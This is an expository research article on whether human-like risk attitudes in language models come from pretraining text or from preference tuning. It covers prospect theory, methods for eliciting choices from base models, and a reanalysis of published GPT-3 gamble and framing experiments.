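# Human-like risk attitudes in base language models before preference tuning

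## Base models, preference tuning and two explanations of human-like risk attitudes

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT and similar assistants start as base models. Their developers then train them further on example answers, and usually also on judgements about which of two answers is better.

Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that people make lopsided choices about gambles. Most people, for instance, turn down an even bet on a coin toss because the possible loss matters more to them than the equal gain. Language models can give similarly lopsided answers, and it is not obvious why. One possible source is the text used in the first stage of training, most of which was written by people. Another is the raters who later compare the model's answers. If the pattern was there before any rater saw an answer, a developer who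 recruited different raters to remove it would be wasting the effort.

A model's "risk attitude" means only a regularity in which option it picks or gives the higher probability. This regularity doesn't show whether the model has feelings.

### Where human judgement enters the training

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text. In *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide for researchers, Barolo (2026) describes the usual mixture as a large part of the public web plus books, computer code, academic papers and Wikipedia. Dolma, the collection that the Allen Institute for AI built for the first of its OLMo models, contains three trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), 85.3 per cent of them from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages.

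In each training step, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Nobody grades answers at this stage. The model learns the regularities of the text, and as Barolo notes, patterns that are over-represented in the data become over-represented in the output. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, which makes it hard to question.

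Next comes instruction tuning, which many developers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The best-known early recipe is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 hired contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 was trained on about 13,000 prompts with their answers. People shape this step heavily, but by writing answers rather than comparing them.

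Preference labels entered at the next step, when the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer to a prompt a score predicting how much the contractors would like it. In the last step, the assistant answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the assistant towards higher scores. These prompts had no human labels, so any influence the rankings had on the finished assistant came through the reward model's scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that it fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

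If labellers tended to rank "take the sure amount" above "take the gamble" in answers to money questions, the reward model would score cautious answers higher. Training with that reward model would then make the assistant more cautious, quite possibly even on gambles that no labeller had seen.

Newer training recipes blur these boundaries in two places, both of which matter for tracing a bias to its source. The first is the meaning of "preference tuning". Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer. These pairs need not come from people, as *Olmo 3*, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks its DPO data down into 125,000 pairs built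 with a rule of thumb about which model's answer to prefer, 125,000 pairs for which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the winning and losing models, and 10,000 machine-made conversations. A model can thus go through preference tuning without any person comparing two of its answers, though human preferences may still influence it indirectly if they shaped the model used as a judge.

The term "base model" is also blurred. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later tuning. The released base model was therefore trained on instructions with answers, but not on preference labels. The *Olmo 3* team also released intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model), so a researcher who wants a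 purer base model can use one from before midtraining.

With such checkpoints, researchers can test one stage at a time. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three base models whose developers published a copy after every later stage: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Unlike the OLMo models, Apertus goes through reinforcement learning before DPO. One branch of OLMo 3, RL-Zero, skips supervised fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

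### How people choose between gambles

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 25 per cent chance of $1,000 and a 75 per cent chance of nothing has an expected value of $250. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, offered 150 people this gamble or a sure $240, and 84 per cent took the $240. This preference for a sure amount over a gamble of equal or higher expected value is called risk aversion.

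Expected utility theory, for decades the standard account of rational choice, can accommodate a preference for a sure $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. It keeps the probabilities but replaces each sum of money with its utility, or its value to the person choosing. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, the person will be cautious about gambles. For example, if utility is the square root of the amount, the sure $240 has a utility of about 15.5, while the gamble has an expected utility of about 7.9, a quarter of the 31.6 for $1,000.

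Other habits are harder to explain with a utility function. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky, in *Prospect Theory*, asked 95 people to choose between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. The gamble has the higher expected value (3,200), yet 80 per cent took the sure sum. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 or a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, 65 per cent chose the 4,000. No utility function allows both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice implies that 3,000 is worth more than four fifths of what 4,000 is worth, and the second implies that it is worth less. Kahneman and Tversky called this the certainty effect, meaning that people give an outcome extra weight because it is guaranteed. The effect is a change in preference between the two questions, so a chooser who played safe both times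 would not show it.

People who avoid risk when choosing between gains often seek it when choosing between losses, a pattern called the reflection effect. When the same two options were presented as losses, 92 per cent of respondents chose an 80 per cent risk of losing 4,000 over a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average.

A framing effect looks similar, but the outcomes stay the same and only the description changes. In the standard example, also from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72 per cent preferred the certain programme. A second group chose between the same two programmes, described by the number of deaths. Under one, 400 people would certainly die, while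 the other offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain programme.

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and it shows most directly when one gamble contains both. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students consider an even chance of losing $100 or winning a larger sum, and varied the larger sum. The median student needed a possible win of $202 to find the bet acceptable, or $61 when the possible loss was $25.

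### The prospect-theory value function

Prospect theory is the model that the two psychologists built to cover these habits together. It measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually the present state of affairs, where expected utility theory looks at a person's total wealth. In the 1992 version a value function turns each outcome x into a subjective value v(x). With the median estimates from their 25 students it reads:

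v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss (x < 0)

Because the exponent of 0.88 is below 1, each further dollar counts for a little less than the one before. This produces risk aversion for gains and risk seeking for losses. The multiplier of 2.25 creates loss aversion by making a loss count 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

An even chance to win $110 or lose $100 has an expected value of 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = +$5, so someone who cared only about averages would accept it. The value function gives 110^0.88 ≈ 62.6 for the win and −2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ −129.5 for the loss. Half of each comes to 31.3 − 64.7, or about −33 in units of subjective value, which makes the bet about as unwelcome as a sure loss of $21. Nearly all of this comes from the 2.25 multiplier on losses. With a multiplier of 1, the bet would be worth about +2.5, and anything above roughly 1.09 makes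 it negative. Refusing this bet is therefore a sign of some loss aversion, but we can infer very little from it about how much.

The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the weight for gains as p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61, and used the same form with 0.69 for losses. For gains, a probability of 10 per cent counts as about 19 per cent, and one of 90 per cent as about 71. The weights barely change the total for the $110 bet (from −33 to −32), but they matter more when the outcome is unlikely. The median student valued a 10 per cent chance of $50 at $9, although its expected value is $5. The same students mostly sought risk with unlikely gains and avoided it with unlikely losses, the reverse of what they did when the probabilities were high. A language model that always took the safe option would therefore not show human-like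 risk attitudes.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. With unweighted probabilities, the fitted value function implies that it takes a gain of about $251 to balance a $100 loss, well above the $202 that the students gave when asked directly. These are medians from 25 people whose pay did not depend on their choices, although Tversky and Kahneman cite other experiments in which real stakes changed little. Yechiam (2018) argues that psychologists over-interpreted the early evidence for loss aversion. It seems safer to ask whether a model leans in the same direction as people than whether it reproduces the estimate of 2.25.

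### What the two explanations predict

One explanation, the pretraining explanation, is that a model's human-like risk attitudes come from the text it was first trained on. The preference-label explanation is that they come from asymmetries in how people judged the model's answers. For example, labellers might have punished gambles that could go wrong more than they rewarded gambles that could go right.

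Instruction data is a third possible source. People who write model answers can put their own caution into them without ever comparing two outputs, and in the InstructGPT project the team of contractors who supplied the rankings also supplied written answers. In their pure forms the three accounts make different predictions:

| Kind of model | Source is the pretraining text | Source is the preference labels | Source is the instruction data |
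|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Human-like effects already present | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |
| Instruction-tuned, no preference labels | Effects about as strong as in the base model | No consistent effect | Effects appear |
| Preference-tuned | Effects remain | Effects appear | Effects remain, with little change |

If a base model shows a human-like risk attitude before anyone has ranked its answers, the pretraining text was sufficient to produce that attitude in that model, and human preference labels are not needed to explain it. If the base model lacks the attitude but the finished assistant has it, either the instruction data or the preference labels could be the source. Comparing only those two models cannot show which, because the assistant was trained on both. Separating the two sources requires an instruction-tuned model that never saw preference labels.

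Even for the middle row, we need to check where the example answers came from. Developers now often have another model write them, and the *Olmo 3* fine-tuning data includes such synthetic examples. If the model that wrote them had gone through RLHF, the new model could pick up its habits by imitation. The same could happen in pretraining, since recent web text contains a lot of chatbot output. Older base models therefore provide cleaner evidence than new ones in this respect.

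Both explanations could be partly right, since tuning may amplify a bias that the base model already has. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from tuning that introduces a bias. Suppose a base model takes the sure option in 60 per cent of gambles with equal expected values, the instruction-tuned version in 65 per cent and the preference-tuned version in 85 per cent. The pretraining text would then have been enough to produce some risk aversion, but preference tuning would have added most of it. Preference tuning could also make a model less human-like than its base model, because raters who rewarded careful arithmetic would push it towards choosing by expected value.

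A rise in cautious answers after tuning may not come from the labels, because tuning also makes a model answer more decisively. If a base model leans slightly but steadily towards caution, its share of cautious answers might grow from 60 to 85 per cent just because its answers have become less noisy, even if the labels didn't favour caution at all. Better evidence that the labels caused the rise would be an effect that changes with their content, for example when two groups of raters with different attitudes to risk label answers from the same model.

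Different effects may also have different origins. Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking across gains and losses among their 25 students, and there is no strong reason to expect one in a language model. Framing effects could come from the pretraining text and loss aversion from the preference labels, or the other way round, so finding one effect in a base model does not establish where the others come from.

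## How to read a choice from a model that only continues text

To test these predictions, researchers need choices from models that only continue text. A base model given "Would you rather have $240 or a 25 per cent chance of $1,000?" might continue with another quiz question, or with a forum reply that has nothing to do with the money. Researchers usually avoid this by writing a text in which the obvious next word is the choice.

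### From a gamble to a probability

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe the standard method in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, where they use it for survey questions. For a gamble, the text might read "Question: Which do you prefer? A. $240 for certain. B. A 25 per cent chance of $1,000. Answer:". The text stops just before the answer, and the researcher then looks up the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token.

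Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.12 to the label for the sure $240 and 0.08 to the label for the gamble. The other 0.80 goes to other continuations, such as a line break or the word "I". Dividing both numbers by their sum, 0.20, gives 0.6 for the sure $240 and 0.4 for the gamble, and the researcher treats these as the model's choice probabilities. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a label with and without a space before it, so Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) add the probabilities of the two in *RBCorr*.

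Dividing by the sum (normalising) hides how much probability falls on the valid labels. Raw probabilities of 0.12 and 0.08 become 0.6 and 0.4, but so do 0.0012 and 0.0008, although a model with the second pair would almost never continue the text with an answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, therefore also record the total probability on the valid labels, which they call completeness. It is 20 per cent for the first pair and 0.2 per cent for the second. They use the word "base" for a Llama Instruct model, so their checks are useful here but their results are not evidence about base models.

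Another method is to let the model write and then search its text for a letter. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, did this with base and tuned models. If they found no valid letter, they tried again up to five times, and dropped the answer if there was still none. Dropping invalid answers has the same drawback as normalising. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely and would turn a choice probability of 0.60 into about 0.64.

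Whichever method they use, careful researchers put every question twice, with the options swapped, and average the results.

### Comparing two matched problems

A probability of 0.6 for the sure amount is hard to interpret by itself. The certainty effect and the framing effect are changes between two matched problems, and Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, measure such changes with the log-odds ratio. The odds of an option are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. The log-odds ratio is the difference between the logarithms of the odds in the two problems:

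ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Suppose that, in the disease problem, a model gives the certain programme a probability of 0.6 when the outcomes are described as lives saved and 0.3 when they are described as deaths. The log-odds ratio is ln(0.6 / 0.4) − ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.25, which means the odds of the certain programme are 3.5 times as high in the first wording. A score of zero would mean that the wording made no difference, and a negative score would mean that it had the opposite effect from the one in people. Among Tversky and Kahneman's respondents, 72 per cent chose the certain programme in the first wording and 22 per cent in the second, which gives a score of about 2.2. This hypothetical model therefore shows the same effect as people, but less strongly.

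Other experimenters use a simpler bias score, the difference between a model's answers to a prompt that should trigger the bias and its answers to a matched neutral prompt. The log-odds have the technical advantage that normalising does not affect them, because they equal the difference between the two labels' raw scores before the network converts those scores into probabilities.

### When the first option wins 90 per cent of the time

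A model that ignores the gamble and picks the first option 90 per cent of the time would choose the sure amount with probability 0.9 when it is listed first and 0.1 when it is listed second. The average is 0.5, the same as for an indifferent model. Its log-odds ratio for any pair of matched problems is zero.

Researchers can catch this by reporting the two orders separately. Less obviously, averaging also shrinks the measured effect of the wording when the model responds to the gamble but has a strong pull towards the first option. Suppose the earlier model, with underlying preferences of 0.6 and 0.3, also has a pull that multiplies the odds of the first option by nine. In the lives-saved wording, the probability of choosing the certain programme is then 0.93 when it comes first and 0.14 when it comes second, an average of 0.54. In the deaths wording, the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.05,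 an average of 0.42. The log-odds ratio calculated from these averages is 0.47, compared with an underlying effect of 1.25.

Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities recovers the full 1.25. This works only if the pull adds the same amount to the log-odds in every problem, which Buchanan and Foster also assume in their estimates.

Label bias could easily distort a comparison between a base model and its tuned version. Bhatt and Ivanova tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, and the tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly over the labels. If an experimenter averages probabilities, a tuned model may therefore seem to have a larger framing effect just because its label bias is weaker. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the tendency to choose "A" in 43 models and found it about as strong in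 tuned models as in base models. The tendency persisted when they moved the letter "A" to other positions, so it is partly a preference for the letter.

Bhatt and Ivanova correct for a model's bias toward particular answer labels by averaging each label's log-probability over 100 calibration questions and subtracting that average from the label's log-probability in every other question. When they applied a correction to a different prompt format, it kept at least 80 per cent of its benefit in only about one case in ten. A correction estimated on one set of gambles may well be wrong for the same gambles in another format. Their method also needs a calibration set in which each label is the right answer equally often. Most gambles have no right answer, but showing each one in both orders achieves a similar balance.

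### No bias or no competence

A log-odds ratio near zero is ambiguous even without a strong label bias. The model may have understood both problems and have no bias. It may have failed to understand them and followed some irrelevant cue, such as the larger number. Or it may be answering at random. Four checks help to tell these apart:

| Check | Understands, has no bias | Follows an irrelevant cue | Answers at random |
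|---|---|---|---|
| A sure gain of $50 or $40, then a sure loss of $50 or $40 | Takes the larger gain and the smaller loss | May take the first option, or the larger number, both times | Takes each about half the time |
| The same gamble in other words | Keeps to the same option | May change with the wording | Stays near half |
| Worked examples before the question | Changes little | May start to respond to the gamble | May improve, if only the format was the obstacle |
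| Comparison with a simulated random chooser | Clearly better on gambles with a better option | May be better or worse | No different |

The first row includes a loss question because a model that simply picks the larger number would pass a test that used only gains.

A base model can look incompetent at a task it can do, as one of Bhatt and Ivanova's results shows. On yes-or-no questions about short stories, where guessing gets half right, the base model Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.0 per cent and its instruction-tuned version scored 86.6. After they corrected for label bias, which accounted for nearly all of this gap, the base model's score rose 28.9 points to 87.9, against 88.7 for the tuned model.

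The survey study is harder to interpret. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders of the options, base models gave almost uniform answers to all 25 questions, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no. They suggest that small models may be unable to use lettered options. The averaging may also have contributed. With the nine-to-one pull described earlier, averaging turns an underlying preference of 0.70 into 0.58, which scores 0.98 on their measure of spread, where 1 is perfectly uniform. So a near-uniform average is weak evidence that a base model has no preference.

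Swapping the order of the options is another check. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 models, some of them base models, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and counted the questions on which the chosen option changed with the order. This flip rate needs no answer key, so it works for gambles too. It fell steeply as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95), and flips were most common where the two leading options had similar probabilities. Frequent flips between closely matched gambles are therefore unsurprising, but frequent flips where one option is plainly better suggest that the model has not understood the task.

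A model that rarely changes its answer when the options are reordered may still misunderstand the question. When Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions on which a model kept giving the same wrong answer rose by 6.2 points. A model could likewise take the sure amount in both orders because it misread the gamble the same way twice.

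Almost any edit to a prompt changes a model's answers a little, so a framing effect should at least be larger than the change from a meaningless edit. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) includes this kind of control for survey questions. Changing the order of the options moved Llama 2 13B's answers by about 46 on the study's scale, while typing errors and scrambled letters moved them by nearly 12. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that models with conventional instruction tuning are often more sensitive to misspellings, rewording and format changes than the base models they came from, including Llama 3 8B.

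Examples in the prompt can show a base model what kind of answer should follow, but they can also teach it a preference. If both examples end with someone taking the sure amount, the obvious continuation is to take it again. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using two placeholder gambles with no real numbers ("a P% chance to win $X") and answering one "B" and the other "A".

Examples and question formats also complicate comparisons between training stages, because a prompt that suits a base model may not suit its tuned version. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 models, used the same sentence-completion prompt for base and instruction-tuned models. Because this prompt might have put the 21 tuned models at a disadvantage, a follow-up tested them again with the task written as a question in the format of their training. For gambles, it seems best to run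 both formats and check whether the difference between the stages appears in both.

The comparison with random answering should come before any discussion of biases. Binz and Schulz ran four sizes of GPT-3 on more than 13,000 gambles, and only the largest did better than chance. Because the other three did not, finding no framing effect in their choices would not be evidence that they are free of that bias.

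### One model, many writers

Suppose a base model passes all these checks and gives the sure amount a probability of 0.6. Whose caution is this? Binz and Schulz ask whether a language model should count as one participant or many, given that it learned to imitate text by many different people. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, make the second view precise. They treat a base model as a mixture over possible writers, which in simplified form is:

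p(answer | text) = Σ p(writer | text) × p(answer | text, writer)

The model's probability for a choice is an average over everyone who might have written the text so far, weighted by how likely each person is to have written it. If the text is equally likely to come from a cautious group, who take the sure amount 90 per cent of the time, and a bold group, who take it 30 per cent of the time, the model gives the sure amount a probability of 0.6. The probability would be the same if all the possible writers were mildly cautious and each took the sure amount 60 per cent of the time.

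The formula describes an ideal model, trained to convergence on representative text, but Kang and colleagues have some evidence that real base models come close. They compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. The base models gave the human replies about as much probability per token as their own, while the tuned models strongly favoured their own. The result supports the general account, but because the conversations didn't involve gambles, it doesn't show that the mixture describes choices about risk correctly.

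If this account is right, a base model's risk attitude should depend on the kind of document it seems to be continuing, because the document changes which writers are likely. Someone answering an economics exam is likely to compute expected values, but someone posting on a day-trading forum may not. Binz and Schulz saw a similar effect when GPT-3 became more cautious after they replaced a casino story with one about investments.

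Wang and colleagues' 13-question risk questionnaire is a more direct test, with higher totals meaning more willingness to take risks. The base model Llama 3.1 8B averaged 27.8 with neutral instructions, 21.4 when the prompt described a cautious person and 31.2 when it described an aggressive one. Random answering could not produce those shifts, so the model was responding to the prompt text. The tuned version's average shifted much more, from 14.7 to 42.2. The prompts were instructions to play a role, which a base model has not been trained to follow, so its smaller shift may not mean that its attitude is harder to change. Kang and colleagues argue that life stories and samples of a person's own dialogue are better ways to get a base model to answer as a particular person.

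A mixture is less of a problem when a model is compared with groups of people, because Tversky and Kahneman's 72 per cent is itself an average over respondents, some of whom would have chosen the same programme under either wording. It is a bigger problem when a researcher fits one utility function to all of a model's choices, as if one person had made them. Wang and colleagues found that such functions fitted base models less well than instruction-tuned ones. Either noise or a mixture could explain the poorer fit.

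Mixing writers also complicates another test of competence, transitivity, which requires a chooser who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z. Imagine three equally common kinds of writer choosing among a sure amount, a moderate gamble and a long shot. The first kind ranks them in that order, the second ranks the moderate gamble first, then the long shot, then the sure amount, and the third ranks the long shot first, then the sure amount, then the moderate gamble. Each writer is consistent, but in the mixture, the sure amount beats the moderate gamble, the moderate gamble beats the long shot, and the long shot beats the sure amount, each with a probability of two thirds.

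*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a single ranking with random noise could not account for the choices of any model tested, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. One of those models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, is not a base model, so the finding may not carry over to base models. But if base models behave the same way, circular preferences between gambles would not by themselves show that a model had failed to understand the gambles.

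## The GPT-3 experiments on gambles and framing

Researchers looking for evidence of human-like biases in a pretrained model most often cite the experiments of Binz and Schulz (preprint 2022; *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023). Jones and Steinhardt gave GPT-3 the disease problem in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022). Both teams found a framing effect. But GPT-3 was a family of models, and OpenAI had tuned some of them on answers that people had written or rated. The problems were also famous, so the training data may have included the usual answers.

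### More than 13,000 gambles

Binz and Schulz took their gambles from a dataset that Peterson and colleagues published in *Science* in 2021. Each prompt labelled the two options F and J.

They scored the choices by regret, which is the expected value of the better option minus that of the chosen one. Someone who takes a sure $3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 has a regret of $200, while someone who always picks the option with the higher expected value has none. Davinci, the largest of the four GPT-3 models and the only one to beat chance, had a higher average regret than people did.

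Regret doesn't measure risk attitude, because both caution and mistakes can increase it. A cautious person who understands every gamble perfectly still gives up some expected value by choosing safer options. Davinci's shortfall could have come from either cause or both. The result does show that Davinci took some account of the amounts and probabilities, so its answers to the bias questions are worth examining.

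Binz and Schulz also checked whether this performance depended on the wording. They wrote 12 versions of the prompt, with a question or a request, three currencies (dollars, euros or generic coins) and two sets of labels, and ran them on 2,500 randomly chosen gambles. With ten of the versions, Davinci again did better than chance and worse than people. With the other two, which were both requests that used the labels F and J, it was not significantly better than chance. These checks measured regret but not the biases, so they leave open whether the biases depend on the wording.

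### Six biases from 13 pairs of problems

To test for the biases, Binz and Schulz adapted 17 problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiments and compared them in pairs, using log-odds ratios. A positive score means the model's choices shifted in the same direction as people's. They reported that Davinci showed three of the six biases.

The preprint's supplement gives Davinci's choice probabilities for all 17 problems and lists 13 pairs, but it doesn't name the bias that each pair tests. The problems themselves make the grouping fairly clear. Calculating the scores from the published probabilities and averaging them within each group gives results that fit all six verdicts:

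| Bias | Score for each pair | Average | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.41 | 0.41 | Found |
| Certainty effect | 0.89, −0.30, 1.30 | 0.63 | Found |
| Overweighting of small probabilities | 2.73, 0.62 | 1.67 | Found |
| Reflection effect | 1.75, −0.74, 2.75, 0.60, −3.81 | 0.11 | Not found |
| Isolation effect | −1.94 | −1.94 | Not found |
| Magnitude perception | −0.06 | −0.06 | Not found |

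The framing result comes from a single pair of problems. In one, the model is given a hypothetical $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the other, it starts with $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both problems offer the same final sums, either $1,500 for certain or an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Davinci's probability of choosing the gamble was 0.52 when the options were framed as gains and 0.62 when they were framed as losses.

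This shift is in the same direction as in humans but small, with a score of 0.41 compared with about 2.2 for Tversky and Kahneman's respondents in the disease problem. Averaging over the two orders of the options may have shrunk the shift. However, an incidental difference in wording could also cause a change of ten percentage points, and there is no control prompt to rule that out.

Davinci's average certainty effect is positive because of two of the three pairs. The exception is Kahneman and Tversky's choice between 3,000 and 4,000, where most people switched to the 4,000 once neither option was certain. Davinci shifted slightly in the opposite direction, giving the $4,000 option a probability of 0.28 when the $3,000 was guaranteed and 0.22 when it was not. In the second pair, the probability Davinci gave the gamble rose from 0.20 to 0.39 once the alternative was no longer guaranteed. In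 the third, which involved losses, it fell from 0.69 to 0.38 once the alternative was no longer a sure loss.

The overweighting result has the highest average, but it could have a simpler explanation. Offered a 45 per cent chance of $6,000 or a 90 per cent chance of $3,000, Davinci gave the $6,000 option a probability of only 0.06. When the chances fell to 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, that probability rose to 0.49. A person who overweights tiny probabilities would shift this way, but so would a model that couldn't tell 0.1 from 0.2 per cent and was close to guessing.

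### The missing reflection effect

The journal version of Binz and Schulz's paper reverses the usual definition of the reflection effect, describing it as seeking risk among gains and avoiding it among losses. A human-like model would have failed the test if they had scored the pairs by that definition.

The supplement shows that they reversed the scoring for some pairs but not others. For the choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, they used the usual definition, in which a positive score means the gamble is more popular when the amounts are losses. For three other pairs, which involve chances of 25 per cent or less, a positive score means more gambling with gains, because people's preferences switch when the outcomes are unlikely.

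Davinci mostly failed to make that switch. It gave the 80 per cent gamble a probability of 0.28 with gains and 0.69 with losses, which matches the human pattern. When the chance is only 0.1 per cent, people are more willing to gamble with gains than with losses, but davinci showed the opposite preference, and by a wider margin. It gave a 0.1 per cent chance of winning $5,000 a probability of 0.10 against a sure $5, and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $5,000 a probability of 0.83 against a sure loss of $5. In four of the five pairs, it was more willing to gamble with losses than with gains.

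The conclusion that GPT-3 showed no reflection effect is therefore easy to misread. Davinci showed the effect fairly consistently in the usual sense of the term, but its effect did not depend on whether the outcome was likely or unlikely, as it does in humans. The large negative score for the $5,000 gamble cancelled most of the positive scores.

### Caution, games and a missing loss-aversion test

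The same probabilities also give a direct indication of risk aversion. Four problems, not counting the two-stage game discussed below, offered a choice between a sure gain and a gamble with an equal or higher expected value. Davinci assigned the gamble probabilities of 0.20, 0.28, 0.10 and 0.52, so it was risk-averse in three of the four.

Davinci was less cautious when the same choice was part of a game. To test the isolation effect, Binz and Schulz described a game with a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second level, where the player would choose between a sure $3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. People tend to ignore the first level and take the sure $3,000. Davinci gave the gamble a probability of 0.28 when the two options appeared without the game, but 0.67 when they were part of it. Davinci didn't prefer the sure amount in two problems about gains, and both describe playing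 a game. There are too few problems to be confident, but if a base model's attitude depends on the kind of text it seems to be continuing, the word "game" may have mattered more than the structure of the choice.

The magnitude result probably deserves no weight. Its loss problem offers a choice between a 25 per cent chance of losing $6,000 and a 25 per cent chance of losing $4,000 with a further "25% chance of 2,000 dollars". The word "losing" is missing before the last amount, so a literal reader would take it for a gain and reasonably prefer that option. The supplement's list also pairs this problem with one about a $5,000 prize, apparently by mistake, instead of the matching problem about gains. That pairing would give a score of 0.87, which doesn't fit the published verdict.

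None of the six biases isolates loss aversion, because none of the 17 problems was designed to combine a possible gain and a possible loss in the same gamble. In prospect theory, greater risk-taking when choosing between losses comes from the curvature of the value function rather than the multiplier that makes losses count more than gains, so it can't be used to measure loss aversion.

### The disease problem with other numbers

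Jones and Steinhardt tested framing much more thoroughly, though with only one story. They used eight population sizes from 60 to 6,000 and 11 survival probabilities from one sixth to five sixths. The certain and risky programmes always had the same expected number of survivors. They wrote each problem in terms of either people saved or deaths, with the risky programme either first or second and labelled either A or B. All the combinations together made 704 prompts.

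The table below gives the share of risky choices. The human figures come from Tversky and Kahneman's original problem, which had a survival probability of one third.

| Wording | Below one half | Exactly one half | Above one half | All prompts | People, at one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 11.3% | 21.9% | 84.4% | 45.4% | 28% |
| Deaths | 60.0% | 46.9% | 93.8% | 74.1% | 78% |

Jones and Steinhardt compare the model's averages over all prompts, about 45 and 74 per cent, with the human figures of 28 and 78 per cent. The comparison is inexact because people answered only the one-third version. The column for probabilities below one half is a closer match, although it covers probabilities from one sixth to two fifths. The model's log-odds ratio in that column is about 2.5, slightly larger than the human 2.2. With 160 prompts in each wording, and with positions and labels balanced,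 their experiment gives far stronger evidence of a framing effect than the single pair in Binz and Schulz's experiment.

The other results in the table look less human. With the lives-saved wording, the model chose the risky programme 11 per cent of the time when the programme would probably fail and 84 per cent of the time when it would probably succeed. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might do the same, since the risky programme feels safer when it has an 80 per cent chance of saving everyone.

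Prospect theory predicts the opposite of what the model did, at least if the functions that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to money also apply to lives. At a survival probability of five sixths, the gamble is worth about 0.64 of the value of saving everyone, and the certain programme about 0.85. At one sixth, the figures are 0.24 and 0.21. People should therefore lean towards the gamble when success is unlikely and towards certainty when it is likely. A crude rule, such as gambling whenever success is likely, would explain this part of the model's behaviour, but not why the wording also mattered.

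The same paper reports another "framing" result that doesn't involve risk, gains or losses. Jones and Steinhardt placed an irrelevant function before a programming task, and two code-writing models, Codex and CodeGen, often copied a line from it into their answers.

### Which GPT-3 answered the questions

OpenAI has used the name "davinci" for models with quite different training:

| Name | Kind of model | Influence of human ratings |
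|---|---|---|
| davinci | The original GPT-3 base model | None |
| text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 | Tuned on written demonstrations and highly rated outputs | Ratings decided which outputs entered the training data |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned with RLHF | Ratings trained a reward model |
| davinci-002 | A later base model | None |

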